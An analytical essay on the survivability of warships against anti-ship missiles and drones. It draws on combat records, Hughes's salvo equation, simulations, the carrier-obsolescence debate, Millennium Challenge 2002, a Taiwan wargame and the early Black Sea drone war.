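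Three weeks later, two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet at the frigate *Ambuscade*. Her crew detected the launches and fired chaff, which drew both missiles away from her. But the missiles flew on and hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship behind her that had been converted to carry aircraft and helicopters. Men had fired machine guns at the missiles to no effect. Twelve people died, and the ship later sank with most of the heavy helicopters meant for the troops ashore.

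In the early hours of 12 June, the crew of the destroyer *Glamorgan* were also alert when an Exocet launched from a trailer on shore approached the ship. They fired an anti-aircraft missile at it and missed. The Exocet killed 13 men and put the ship out of action for 36 hours.

The two British carriers stayed well to the east of the islands to reduce the danger from aircraft and missiles. This gave their fighters less time over the landing area, where Argentine bombers sank several ships. Argentina fired only five air-launched Exocets in the war, one of them in an unsuccessful attack meant for the carrier *Invincible*. The missiles destroyed two ships and helped keep the carriers at a distance, but the carriers continued to operate and Britain retook the islands. A submarine arguably did more than any missile to keep a carrier out of the war, since Argentina's carrier took little part after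 a British submarine torpedoed the cruiser *General Belgrano*.

In May 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistook the American frigate *Stark* for an Iranian ship in the Persian Gulf and fired two Exocets at it, about 30 seconds apart. Both hit, although only one warhead exploded. The crew had the equipment to defend the ship but did not use it against the missiles. Schulte attributes this to inattentiveness and complacency. Thirty-seven sailors died. The crew saved the ship, but it was out of action for nearly a year and a half.

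### Schulte's count

For a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, John Schulte, an American naval lieutenant, tried to collect every case of an anti-ship missile fired in combat. His data run from the attack on the *Eilat* to 1992. He divided the targets into merchant ships and other vessels with no defence, warships that could have defended themselves but did not, and ships that did defend themselves.

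| Target | Missiles | Hits | Hit rate | Largest group in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenceless | 63 | 57.5 | 91% | 53 Exocets fired at merchant ships in the Iran–Iraq War |
| Able to defend but did not | 38 | 26 | 68% | 14 small British missiles fired at Iraqi vessels in 1991 |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 26% | 97 missiles fired in the 1973 war |

The half hit is the near miss that sank the fishing boat. The large gap between the last two rows suggests that a warship's readiness matters a great deal. But 26% underestimates the danger to a warship with working equipment and a trained crew, because Schulte put ships that failed to respond through surprise, inattention or a malfunction in the middle row. A navy planning for war has to expect some of those failures. In the last two rows combined, 58 of 159 missiles hit, or 36%.

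Four-fifths of the missiles in the "defended" row were fired in one war between small boats, and half of those were Styx missiles, which Israel had learned to defeat. The remaining 24 missiles in the row scored 13 hits.

Schulte also reported that the hit rate against defended ships had risen to 45% in attacks from the *Sheffield* onward, and concluded that the trend favoured the missile. That figure comes from nine hits in twenty shots. With so few shots, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, even if every shot were independent, and missiles fired in the same salvo are not. American missiles scored eight of the nine hits, all on Libyan and Iranian vessels. Of the seven missiles fired at British or American ships counted as defended, only one hit. But the seven include the two Exocets that missed the *Ambuscade* and then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*. Schulte's tables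 count those two hits in the middle row, although his text calls the *Atlantic Conveyor* a defended target. Including them would raise the figure to three hits in seven.

Decoys and jamming had a much better record than guns and missiles. Schulte found only one confirmed case of a ship shooting down an anti-ship missile with a missile of its own. In that case, in February 1991, the British destroyer *Gloucester* destroyed an Iraqi Silkworm aimed at the *Missouri*, an American Second World War battleship that the Navy had brought back into service.

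The thesis also estimates that, on average, 1.2 hits put a ship out of action and 1.8 sank it. Hammes applies the first figure to surface warships in general, but Schulte warned that most of the ships hit were small and that the analysis was unreliable for warships above 7,000 tons; a large American carrier displaces about 100,000 tons.

The only evidence on ships of that size comes from tankers in the Iran–Iraq War. Of the freighters and tankers of 13,000 to 30,000 tons hit by missiles, 20% sank and 60% suffered major damage. Of the tankers of 70,000 to 300,000 tons, 60% suffered heavy damage and the rest minor damage. Size evidently helps a ship stay afloat, but a carrier that stays afloat may still be unable to launch aircraft if its flight deck is damaged, whereas a tanker can deliver its oil with a hole in its side.

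Schulte's adviser, Wayne Hughes, used this record in his work on the salvo equation. The Navy restricted the thesis until 2009, but the Navy League argues that its data on small ships shaped thinking about missile defence for decades. The Center for Maritime Strategy points out that the data are also limited because none of these battles was between navies of comparable strength. Their articles reinterpret Schulte's figures and add no new count. The sample contains no missile hit on a carrier and no mass attack on a fleet with several layers of defence.

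### Rickover's two days

The American admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led the development of nuclear-powered warships, testified before Congress in 1982, at the end of his career. Kinkead quotes the exchange in *Aircraft Carriers*, a 1987 letter to the Los Angeles Times. Senator William Proxmire asked how long an aircraft carrier would last in an all-out war, and Rickover answered, "About two days." Asked about the whole carrier fleet, he said he did not know. He added that if both sides used ballistic missiles, having carriers would make no difference.

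Rickover's two-day forecast was about all-out war with the Soviet Union, in which nuclear weapons might have destroyed airfields and ports just as quickly. He probably had submarines in mind as much as anti-ship missiles. The forecast did not imply that carriers were useless in smaller wars, and the Falklands campaign a few months later depended on two of them.

Rickover's guess of two days was not absurd. The Soviet navy had spent decades preparing to attack American carriers with missiles from aircraft, ships and submarines at the same time, a far heavier attack than any in Schulte's data. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without launching such an attack, and in later arguments about Chinese ballistic missiles, neither side could cite a battle that had tested Rickover's guess.

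## The arithmetic of overwhelming a ship's defences

No navy has faced the kind of mass attack Rickover had in mind, so analysts study it with models. The best known comes from Schulte's adviser, Wayne Hughes, a retired American navy captain. Hughes introduced it in a 1986 book, *Fleet Tactics*, explained it at length in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992), and published it in a journal as *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). The Center for Maritime Strategy says his "salvo equations" have become a standard way of understanding cruise missile combat.

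### The salvo equation

In words, the number of ships disabled equals the good shots fired, minus the shots stopped, divided by the hits needed to disable one ship. In simplified notation:

*L* = (*aA* − *dB*) / *h*

- *A* is the number of attacking ships, aircraft or launchers, and *a* is the number of good shots each one fires in a salvo. A good shot would hit if the target did nothing about it.
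- *B* is the number of defending ships, and *d* is the number of good shots each can stop in one salvo.
- *h* is a ship's staying power, the number of hits that will disable it.
- *L* is the number of ships disabled. It cannot fall below zero or rise above *B*.

Hughes counted ships put out of action rather than ships sunk, because sinking one takes roughly two to four times as much ordnance. He assumed that the attackers have found their targets and are within range, that they spread their shots evenly, and that each hit removes the same share of a ship's fighting power. He also assumed that the defence stops every well-aimed shot until it reaches its limit and none after that. The shots of a salvo arrive almost together, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combats Equations* (1991) describes such exchanges as pulses of combat power, unlike the continuous attrition of a gun battle.

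Suppose forty weapons attack four ships. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Weapons arriving together | Stopped | Get through | Hits to disable a ship | Ships disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ship stops eight | 40 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Same, but four weapons malfunction | 36 | 32 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Same as the first, with small warheads | 40 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Each ship stops ten | 40 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
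| Four separate waves of ten | 10 at a time | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the first case, 32 weapons do no damage and the other eight disable the whole force. If each ship could stop two more, the attack would fail completely. The same forty weapons would also fail if they arrived ten at a time, as long as the ships had ammunition, so arriving together matters more than total numbers.

Small warheads reduce the number of ships disabled from four to one. The attacker could make up for this by sending 64 weapons, of which 32 would get through, but only if enough small hits together disable a ship. One small warhead might wreck a radar and put the ship out of action while several others did little, so using a single value of *h* for every hit is a crude approximation.

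### Decoys, targeting and luck

Hughes later added multipliers for how well the attackers find their targets, how alert the defenders are, and how well decoys work. The timing of decoys matters a great deal. If they draw off a fifth of the forty weapons before the ships open fire, the ships stop the remaining 32. If they work only on weapons that have already got past the ships' fire, they reduce eight hits to between six and seven, which is still enough to disable three ships. Poor targeting weakens an attack in the same way as early decoys. Defenders suffer just as badly from inattention, and Schulte's record includes many ships that never fired at the missiles that hit them.

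An attacker may do better by concentrating fire on some ships than by spreading it evenly. Suppose each of four ships can stop ten weapons and the attacker has forty. If the attacker sends ten at each ship, all forty are stopped. If it sends twenty at each of two ships, and the other two are too far away to help, ten get through to each target and disable both. Hughes doubted that attackers would know enough or control their fire well enough to distribute it this precisely. A swarm in the strict sense, whose members divide up targets among themselves, might do it better.

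Real defences also let some weapons through before they reach their limit. If the ships get one shot at each of forty weapons, and each shot has a 90% chance of stopping its target, four weapons get through on average. The chance that none does is about 1.5%. Splitting the attack into waves helps the defence only if the ships have time to shoot again. With two shots at each weapon, the average falls to 0.4, but the chance that at least one gets through is still about one in three.

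Armstrong's *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (2005) replaced Hughes's fixed numbers with random ones. In one example, two identical fleets of six ships fire at each other, and by Hughes's equation both lose every ship. Armstrong calculated that each fleet would have a 46% chance of keeping at least one. In another example, with more reliable missiles, adding a seventh ship to one fleet raised its chance of a clear victory from 19% to 67%. Chance makes the change from failure to success more gradual, but a small difference in strength can still greatly change the odds. Armstrong also found that the weaker side should look for battles with unpredictable results, since it would probably lose a predictable one.

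The equation is much better at explaining battles than at predicting them. One of Hughes's students, Thomas Beall, tested simple models of this kind on fourteen battles from the two world wars. They fitted well, but only because Beall knew how many ships had fired, at what, and how often they had hit. Without that information, Hughes wrote, a model's predictive power is "nil", however detailed it is. Armstrong (2004), in *Effects of lethality on naval combat models*, quotes Hughes's warning that results are "very parameter dependent". An analyst can therefore use the equation to work out what would have to be true for a swarm to beat a fleet, but not to prove that it would, because the answer depends mostly on the values chosen for *d* and *h*.

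### When numbers count double

In an older set of equations, greater numbers sometimes bring a much larger advantage. An American naval lieutenant, J. V. Chase, worked out the equations for gun battles in 1902, but the Navy kept his paper confidential until 1972. They are named after Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who reached the same result independently during the First World War.

Lanchester's square law applies when every ship can fire at every enemy and can switch targets as soon as one is out of action. A larger fleet then does more damage and divides the enemy's fire among more ships, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers. If ten ships fight five of equal quality until one side is destroyed, the larger fleet has √(10² − 5²), or about 8.7, ships left. His linear law applies when units fight one at a time or fire blindly into an area. Strength then grows only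 in proportion to numbers, and the larger fleet would have five ships left.

Salvos change this because a fleet can launch its whole attack before it suffers any losses. Hughes found that in the carrier battles of 1942, one carrier's aircraft could disable about one enemy carrier. If three carriers and two carriers attack each other simultaneously, the larger force disables both opponents but loses two of its own. In a gun battle under the square law, it would have lost less than one. If the two carriers find the enemy first and attack, only one enemy carrier is left to strike back. Numbers still help, but finding the enemy first can matter more, so premise 2 deserves as much attention as premise 3.

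The square law's extra advantage from greater numbers does not apply to one-way attack drones used against ships, because each drone attacks only once. An extra drone mainly uses up the defenders' ammunition until there are more drones than the defence can stop, after which each one adds about one hit. The square law fits better when both sides have drones that can shoot repeatedly.

Having more ships helps a fleet defend itself. Hughes found that numerical superiority was the most consistently useful advantage. To match a fleet with twice as many ships, each ship in the smaller fleet needs twice the striking, defensive and staying power. Staying power is particularly hard to double. Hughes cites research on Second World War damage showing that the ordnance needed to disable a ship increased much less than in proportion to its size.

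This is a serious argument for more and smaller ships, but the equation treats ships as interchangeable. It omits the value of a carrier's aircraft, which might destroy launchers before they fire, and of anything else the carrier does besides fighting other ships. Hughes warned that it understates the value of toughness because it leaves out mines and torpedoes. It also cannot account for a salvo that changes a battle without hitting anything, like the German torpedo attack that made Jellicoe turn away at Jutland.

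### What the cost-exchange ratio leaves out

*The Price of Doubt* (Jackson 2026), an American Marine officer's essay on the Iran war, compares $20,000 drones with interceptors costing millions. At $2 million per interceptor, the ratio is 100 to 1. Press reports about $2,000 drones gave even worse ratios. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls such comparisons misleading because they ignore the complexity of the fighting and the value of what the defence protects.

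The next table shows the forty-weapon attack counted in different ways, using $2 million interceptors against $20,000 drones with small warheads. The other figures are invented, and each row adds to the one above.

| What the comparison includes | Attacker | Defender | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 drones and 32 interceptors | $0.8 million | $64 million | $80 |
| $15 million for the attacker's launchers, sensors and losses | $15.8 million | $64 million | $4 |
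| Guns that stop 24 of the 32 drones for $20,000 each | $15.8 million | $16.5 million | $1 |
| $200 million to repair the ship disabled by the leakers | $15.8 million | $216.5 million | $14 |

The ratio starts at 80, falls to 1 and then rises to 14, although the attack is the same throughout. A ratio is therefore of little use without a list of what it includes.

A captain deciding whether to fire only has to compare the cost of the missile with the damage it is likely to prevent. If a drone has a 10% chance of doing $200 million of damage, stopping it saves $20 million on average, so a $2 million missile is worth firing. But the navy that buys the missiles also has to consider how the attacker will respond. If the attacker adds one drone to every salvo, the navy has to be able to stop one more. If each addition costs the navy 100 times as much as it costs the attacker, the navy will eventually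 run out of money unless it is vastly richer.

Writing about missile defence of the American homeland in *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow (2022) objects to giving this test so much weight. Costlow argues that critics apply it only to missile defence and overlook the wider strategic situation. The objection is fair for a defence against a few missiles that could destroy a city, but it is less persuasive for a warship that may have to repel cheap drones every week, since the attacker can keep repeating the exchange.

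Cheaper defences are the obvious remedy. *Air and Missile Defense*, a briefing from CSBA, another Washington think tank, proposes protecting bases with an inner ring of low-cost interceptors, guns, lasers and high-power microwaves. Ships can use similar weapons, and each use of jamming costs almost nothing. But most of these weapons have a short range, so ships have little time to use them. A drone flying at 100 knots takes about 39 seconds to cover two kilometres, while a missile at 300 metres per second takes less than seven. A much smaller number of missiles may therefore overwhelm guns that cope well with slow drones. Jamming does little against a drone that can find its target without a radio link or satellite navigation.

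Counting the value of the protected ship does not always favour the defender either. When a warship guards merchant traffic, its purpose is to make others willing to sail. Jackson argues that insurers price in the possibility of a single weapon getting through, so even a very good interception record may not bring the merchant ships back.

### Magazine depth

A defence that is never saturated can still run out of ammunition. Suppose each of the four ships carries forty interceptors and fires two at every incoming weapon. Together they can engage eighty weapons. Eight waves of ten drones would fail completely, but $1.6 million worth of drones would have used up all the interceptors, worth $320 million. The ships would have only guns and jamming against a ninth wave.

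A sensible captain would leave before running out of missiles. Warships normally reload their large missiles in port, because a crane has to lower each one into a vertical tube, which is difficult and dangerous on a rolling ship. If the port is four days away and reloading takes two, the ship is gone for ten days. If it can fight for only ten days before leaving again, the navy needs two ships to keep one in place, so an attacker can halve the number of ships on station without hitting any of them.

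A country's stock of interceptors can run out, just as a ship's can. CSIS's *Are We Running Out of Missile Defense Interceptors?* introduced a study of how far recent fighting, especially the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, had depleted American stocks. Jackson adds that the fleet has been using interceptors faster than industry can replace them, and that it needs the same missiles for a possible war in the Pacific. An interceptor that factories cannot replace for years may be worth much more to a navy than its price. Attackers can run short too, but cheap drones are usually quicker to build than missiles that intercept other missiles.

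### What simulated swarms show

Two simulation studies from 2026 examine the use of drones to defend against other drones. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues simulated 50 attackers approaching a "high-value unit", which could represent a ship. A computer planned the defenders' flight paths. The attackers steered away from defenders, so the defenders could protect the unit partly by herding them.

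The researchers calculated how many defenders would reduce the predicted chance of losing the unit to almost zero, using three ways of handling losses.

| Treatment of lost defenders | Attackers have 10% more range | Defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| They continue to repel attackers | 21 | 21 |
| Their effect fades as their chance of survival falls | About 52 | 37 |
| Their effect ends when that chance reaches 50% | About 65 | 30 |

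The first method contains an error that Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding", in which attackers keep avoiding defenders that are almost certainly dead. When the attackers have the longer range, this error makes the defence look two or three times as efficient as it does under the other methods, and the first method's answer stays the same when the defenders have the longer range instead. In 200 random runs at each of four test points, the other two methods predicted the unit's fate much better. However, they give different numbers of defenders, and neither is consistently more cautious. The researchers warn against using the numbers to decide how large a real force should be.

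In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) varied the size of two swarms and the range and rate of fire of their weapons. The number of defenders needed rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers, but only as about the 0.6 power of the attackers' relative rate of fire. Doubling each defender's rate of fire therefore reduced the number needed by about a third. That exponent is closer to the 0.5 of Lanchester's square law, which describes fleets in a gun battle, than to the 1 of his linear law, which describes units fighting one at a time.

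The number of drones did not always determine the result. In one run with 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers won because their programming made them fly around the defenders, which then had to chase them. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a threshold, the attacking swarm became as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. Clark and colleagues had not expected a threshold, because their weapon formulas were smooth. They limit their conclusions to the scenario they modelled.

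Neither study limits the defenders' ammunition. In the model used by Walton and colleagues, each defender can also damage every attacker within range at once, so attackers cannot saturate it as they can saturate a ship.

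## The argument over carriers, 1990s to 2026

In March 1996, while China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two carrier strike groups to the area. China had no good way to threaten them, and it soon began investing in anti-ship missiles that could. This revived an argument, quieter since the Soviet Union broke up, over whether carriers could survive a major war. The best-known critic of the carrier since then has been Jerry Hendrix, a naval flight officer who became a defence analyst.

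### Hendrix's case

Hendrix (2013) wrote in *At What Cost a Carrier?* that the carrier was in danger of becoming like the battleship. The new *Gerald R. Ford* cost $13.5 billion, nearly twice as much as the carrier before it, but the Navy expected it to launch only a third more flights a day. A whole carrier strike group cost about $6.5 million a day to run.

Hendrix also worked out what it cost to deliver a bomb. A carrier fighter cost about $120 million over its life, including fuel, repairs and pilot training. He estimated from budget records that the Navy had used about 16,000 air-to-ground weapons in ten years, or 16 for each of its 1,000 strike aircraft. Delivering each bomb therefore cost $7.5 million, compared with $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

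Hudson Institute's *America's Defense Still Requires Aircraft Carriers*, a reply from another Washington think tank, objects that Hendrix's comparison includes the cost of the aircraft that drops the bomb but not the cost of the ship that fires the Tomahawk. The objection is fair, although Hendrix had left out the cost of the carrier too. Which weapon is cheaper also depends on how much fighting there is. Lexington Institute (2025), a think tank that receives money from defence contractors, estimates that 44 carrier fighters could deliver 220 weapons a day in a Pacific war, or five each. At that rate, an aircraft that survived twelve days would have delivered 60 weapons, enough to bring its cost per weapon down to the Tomahawk's $2 million. Hendrix replies that modern wars have fewer targets. That was true of Iraq and Afghanistan, but a war with China would probably have thousands.

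His argument about distance is harder to answer. After the Cold War no other navy could challenge the American one, so carriers could sail close to their targets. The Pentagon had cancelled the planned replacement for the Navy's long-range A-6 bomber, and the Navy retired the A-6 and relied on the shorter-ranged F/A-18. The table gives approximate distances in nautical miles. The figures for the 1950s and 2015 come from Hendrix's *The Future of the Carrier Air Wing Looks Dim* (2015), and those for 1996 and 2006 come from HRANA's essay *Rebuild Range or Face Irrelevance*.

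| Aircraft or missile | Reach without refuelling |
|---|---|
| Average carrier aircraft, 1950s | 1,200 |
| Average carrier aircraft, 1996 | Over 800 |
| Average carrier aircraft, 2006 and 2015 | Under 500 |
| Chinese DF-21D missile | 945 |
| Chinese DF-26 missile | 2,200 |

The DF-21D and DF-26 are ballistic missiles that China launches from trucks. They leave the atmosphere, and their warheads can steer towards a ship on the way down. If the launchers and the carrier's targets are both on the coast, a carrier has to sail about 445 nautical miles inside the DF-21D's range before an aircraft of average range can reach the targets, which takes about 15 hours at 30 knots. Against the DF-26, it takes more than two days at the same speed.

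Hendrix took the highest estimate of the DF-21D's price, $11 million, and calculated that China could build 1,227 of them for the price of one *Ford*. The defending ships would have to stop every missile, because a single hit might put the carrier out of action. The comparison leaves out the cost of the launchers, satellites and radars that the missiles need, and most of the reply to Hendrix is about those systems.

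He also thought that Americans had become "far too cautious" to use their carriers as intended, according to Air & Space's *The Future of Aircraft Carriers*, which reported on his January 2015 debate at the Naval Academy. If a president keeps a carrier out of a dangerous sea for fear of losing it, the enemy gets, without attacking, much of the benefit of sinking it. The Hudson Institute answers that a carrier costs less than half of one percent of five years of US defence spending, but money could not replace a lost carrier during a war. A better answer to the charge of caution is that the United States sent three carrier strike groups against Iran in 2026, although Buckby points out in *Supercarrier Paradox* that Iran lacked the surveillance to track them reliably, whereas China might be able to do so.

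### The reply

Bryan McGrath, a former destroyer captain who worked at the Hudson Institute, argued against Hendrix in the debate. He said the Navy can update a carrier by changing its aircraft, and pointed out that 43 models flew from the *Enterprise* in its fifty years of service. On this view, the air wing's short range was a choice that suited the 1990s, and the Navy can reverse it.

The two men disagreed less than the question "Is the carrier obsolete?" suggests, since both thought the air wing had to change. Hendrix wanted to put long-range combat drones on the existing carriers, stop building new ones, and let the last retire around 2065. Small ships would take over showing the flag in peacetime. For attacks on land, he wanted more submarines like the four converted *Ohio*-class boats, which can carry up to 155 Tomahawks each. Such submarines are large and expensive, so even the carrier's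 leading critic did not expect cheap weapons to do all of its job.

The carrier's defenders also rely on its mobility. The missiles that threaten carriers can also hit airfields, which cannot move. Partly for this reason, *Sharpening the Spear*, by Cropsey, McGrath and Walton, concludes that the growing threat increases the need for carriers. The defenders also stress that an attack requires a long kill chain, from finding the ship to hitting it, which jamming, fighters and the escorts' interceptors can break.

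A ballistic missile takes about 12 minutes to fly 1,500 kilometres, and a carrier at 30 knots moves about 11 kilometres in that time. A warhead that can search and steer may be able to correct for that movement, but it is much less likely to find the carrier if the sighting was already an hour old at launch. The dispute therefore depends on how often China can update a carrier's position in wartime, and the evidence on that is mostly secret. Buckby's *The Aircraft Carrier Isn't Dead Yet* describes how China has been improving its chances of tracking carriers with satellites, long-range radar and patrol aircraft.

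The Hudson Institute's essay proposes first using submarines, bombers and cyberattacks to damage China's surveillance network. The carrier would then move in, launch its aircraft and leave. Repeating this would gradually make it safer for the carrier to come closer. But the essay also accepts that fear of nuclear retaliation might rule out attacks on the Chinese mainland, where much of the network is. The plan also makes the carrier depend on other forces to make its approach safer, which weakens the claim that nothing else can do its job.

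CSBA's *Regaining the High Ground at Sea* takes a position between the two. It says the Navy needs aircraft with more range and endurance, and that if it can't get them, its leaders should reconsider whether to keep investing in carriers.

The 2026 Hoover Institution essay on the carrier air wing argues that small weapons need a large ship to carry them to a distant war. It therefore proposes keeping the 100,000-ton carrier but changing its aircraft, perhaps by adding very large ones that release small one-way attack drones. It harshly criticizes the present air wing, which has gone from more than a dozen specialized types of aircraft to three main ones.

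The need to transport small weapons explains why the United States wants large ships, but it doesn't mean those ships would survive. Near Taiwan, China could launch its missiles and drones from its own territory, while the Americans would have to bring theirs across an ocean. Nor does the need for transport mean the ships must be carriers, since submarines and converted merchant ships can also carry missiles a long way.

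### Millennium Challenge 2002

Critics of the carrier often cite Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise held in the summer of 2002. It cost $250 million, involved 13,500 people, and combined computer simulation with live forces. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side, called Red.

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account. The American side, Blue, issued an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he decided to strike first. When the Blue fleet came within range, he fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives attacked. The assault, which Van Riper said was over in "five, maybe ten minutes", saturated the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the carrier.

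The organizers had real troops waiting to practise a landing, some of them available for only 36 hours, so they refloated the ships and carried on. They later forbade Red to shoot at Blue's transport aircraft and ordered it to put its air defences in the open. Van Riper stepped down after six days. Senior officers denied rigging the exercise, but the official report, made public years later, said they had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted".

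Restarting the exercise was reasonable because it had other purposes. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), which is very critical of Van Riper, notes that early Red victories and resets are common. Scripting the rest of it was a bigger problem, because the organizers then presented the exercise as support for their ideas about future warfare.

It is much less clear whether the attack itself was realistic. General Buck Kernan, who ran the command responsible, gave two reasons for doubt at a press briefing, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). First, the live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes off the American coast, and the computer copied their positions, which put the simulated fleet in plain sight of the enemy's shore instead of over the horizon. Second, the organizers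 had switched off some of the simulated ships' self-defence systems because the systems kept shooting at civilian traffic.

Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes a different fault. The simulated fleet's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare therefore reassessed the damage, excluding hits from air-launched missiles, and found that this would have saved only one cruiser. But the reassessment doesn't address either of Kernan's points. According to Naval Gazing, the 752-page official report never mentions Kernan's explanation.

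Even the number of ships lost is in dispute. A post on OODA Loop gives 16, but the exercise's controllers ruled that only four had been destroyed, none of them major warships. Van Riper says they chose that number to leave Blue enough ships to continue.

Some of the artificial conditions favoured Blue. It had weapons that would not exist by 2007, and Red could not start attacks at night. But the geography is the best evidence of a realistic weakness. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) says that Red's boats reportedly circled near the fleet until their presence seemed normal, then attacked on a code word in a radio call to prayer. Such a surprise is plausible in the Strait of Hormuz, where distances are short and small boats are common, but it would be much harder in the open Pacific.

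Millennium Challenge therefore shows that a fleet near a hostile shore might lose to an attack its commanders had not considered. It does not show how likely that is, because nobody knows how many missiles the defences would have stopped had they been working. Exercises are often most useful when they reveal a danger like this, provided the organizers take it seriously. According to the same Naval Institute article, Japanese officers lost several carriers in a wargame before Midway, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings.

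### The Taiwan wargame of 2023

CSIS, a Washington think tank, designed a wargame in which China invades Taiwan in 2026, played it 24 times in 2022 and published the results in January 2023. Cancian and Heginbotham report in *The First Battle of the Next War* that the invasion failed in most versions, but the winners' losses were very heavy. According to ABC 17 News, the United States usually lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and about 3,200 troops in three weeks. Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* puts China's losses at 90% of its amphibious fleet and 52 major surface warships.

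The loss of two carriers in most versions of the game is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the results were not independent. In the basic scenario, the United States had sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan before the war to deter China, which put them within reach of Chinese missiles when it began. All the runs also relied on the designers' estimates of how well those missiles would find and hit ships, and more runs would not correct any errors in those estimates.

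CSIS's *Wargaming a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (2023) calls the size of China's missile stocks "highly uncertain". The basic scenario assumed that all of China's conventional ballistic missiles would be available, with the right warheads for attacking targets on land. Variations gave China 50% more or 25% fewer of its longer-range missiles. A wargame is most informative when it varies its assumptions in this way, because it shows how much each one affects the result.

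The game gives some support to both sides of the carrier debate. The United States could lose two carriers and still defeat the invasion, which suggests that it relied heavily on other forces. But most of the American aircraft lost were on the ground at their bases, so land-based aircraft, the alternative to carriers, were vulnerable too. The game is also weak evidence about cheap weapons, since the missiles that did the damage cost millions of dollars each.

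CSIS's *The Future of Seapower* says that wargames at four institutions, including the Hudson Institute, have also raised doubts about whether large surface warships could survive a war with China. Missile attacks could force these ships back hundreds of miles. CSIS's *The Next Offset* concludes that the United States needs fewer large surface ships and more attack submarines, bombers, long-range missiles and cheap drones.

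### What navies are buying

Navies know more about their weapons than outside analysts do, so their spending is also evidence of whether carriers are obsolete. China's third carrier, the *Fujian*, entered service in November 2025 with electromagnetic catapults like the *Ford*'s. The Pentagon's report on China's armed forces that December said China aimed to have nine carriers by 2035. American law requires the Navy to keep at least eleven, and at the end of 2025 the Navy had three more *Ford*-class carriers on order or under construction.

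On 22 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced a new class of American "battleships" of 30,000 to 40,000 tons, three or four times the size of a current destroyer. They would rely mainly on missiles, including hypersonic ones, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

Britain is cancelling plans to buy conventional frigates and building a "hybrid navy" around AI-controlled drones, according to Stringer (2026), in *Can the Royal Navy exploit the drone revolution?* Stringer, a retired air marshal, compares this navy to HMS *Warrior*, a warship of the 1860s that had both a steam engine and sails and served for only ten years. The comparison suggests that mixed fleets may not last, but not that large ships will disappear, since Stringer says those hybrids were followed by the dreadnought.

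The United States is adding drones to its carrier groups. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that in October 2026 the *Theodore Roosevelt*'s group became the first to deploy with an uncrewed surface vessel. The Navy has not said what the vessel is or what it carries. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, had said a week earlier that drones that worked in Ukraine would have trouble crossing 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. Shephard asks what would happen to uncrewed vessels if the ship controlling them sank.

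All this spending may mean that admirals have seen the secret evidence and still think large ships are worth building, or that they are buying what they are used to. Hendrix compares the American attachment to carriers with the Persians' to chariots and the Romans' to legions. Only one American shipyard builds large carriers, and many jobs and careers depend on them. Ships also serve for decades, as the Hoover Institution's *The Surface Fleet* points out, so a fleet always reflects old decisions. The United States, for example, was still finishing battleships in 1944.

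China's carriers are the best evidence that navies buy carriers out of informed judgement rather than tradition. China had no carrier tradition to protect in the 1990s, and it knows better than anyone how well its own missiles work. Yet it may want carriers for prestige or for use against weaker countries, and near home its land-based missiles would protect them. Its purchases suggest that carriers are useful for something, but not that they could survive off an enemy's coast in a major war.

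The American battleship is much weaker evidence, because a president has announced it but nobody has built it. One gap in American spending is also hard to explain as informed judgement. Both sides of the carrier debate agree that the air wing needs more range, and aircraft that refuel others in flight are an obvious way to provide it. The Hoover essay dates the Navy's effort to build an uncrewed refuelling aircraft to 2006, but by 2026 no carrier had an operational unit of them.

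## Sea drones against the Russian fleet, 2022 to 2026

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine had almost no navy. Russia had captured most of Ukraine's ships in Crimea in 2014, and in the first days of the invasion the crew of Ukraine's only frigate scuttled it to keep Russia from capturing it. Russia's Black Sea Fleet blockaded Ukraine's ports, fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and threatened to land troops near Odesa. By the end of 2023, much of the fleet had left its main base at Sevastopol, in Crimea, for Novorossiysk on the Russian coast, and merchant ships were sailing from Odesa again.

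Missiles had done most of the serious damage to the Russian fleet by the time it moved. Sea drones get most of the credit, but they had sunk only small craft by then.

### The loss of the *Moskva*

On 13 April 2022, two Ukrainian Neptune missiles fired from the shore hit the cruiser *Moskva*, the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet. They started a fire that reached her ammunition, and she sank the next day. At about 12,000 tons, she was the largest warship sunk by an enemy since the *General Belgrano* in 1982. Russia admits the fire and the explosion but has never said that missiles caused them. The US Department of Defense confirmed Ukraine's account. Estimates of the dead range from 20 (Russia) to about 450 (Ukraine).

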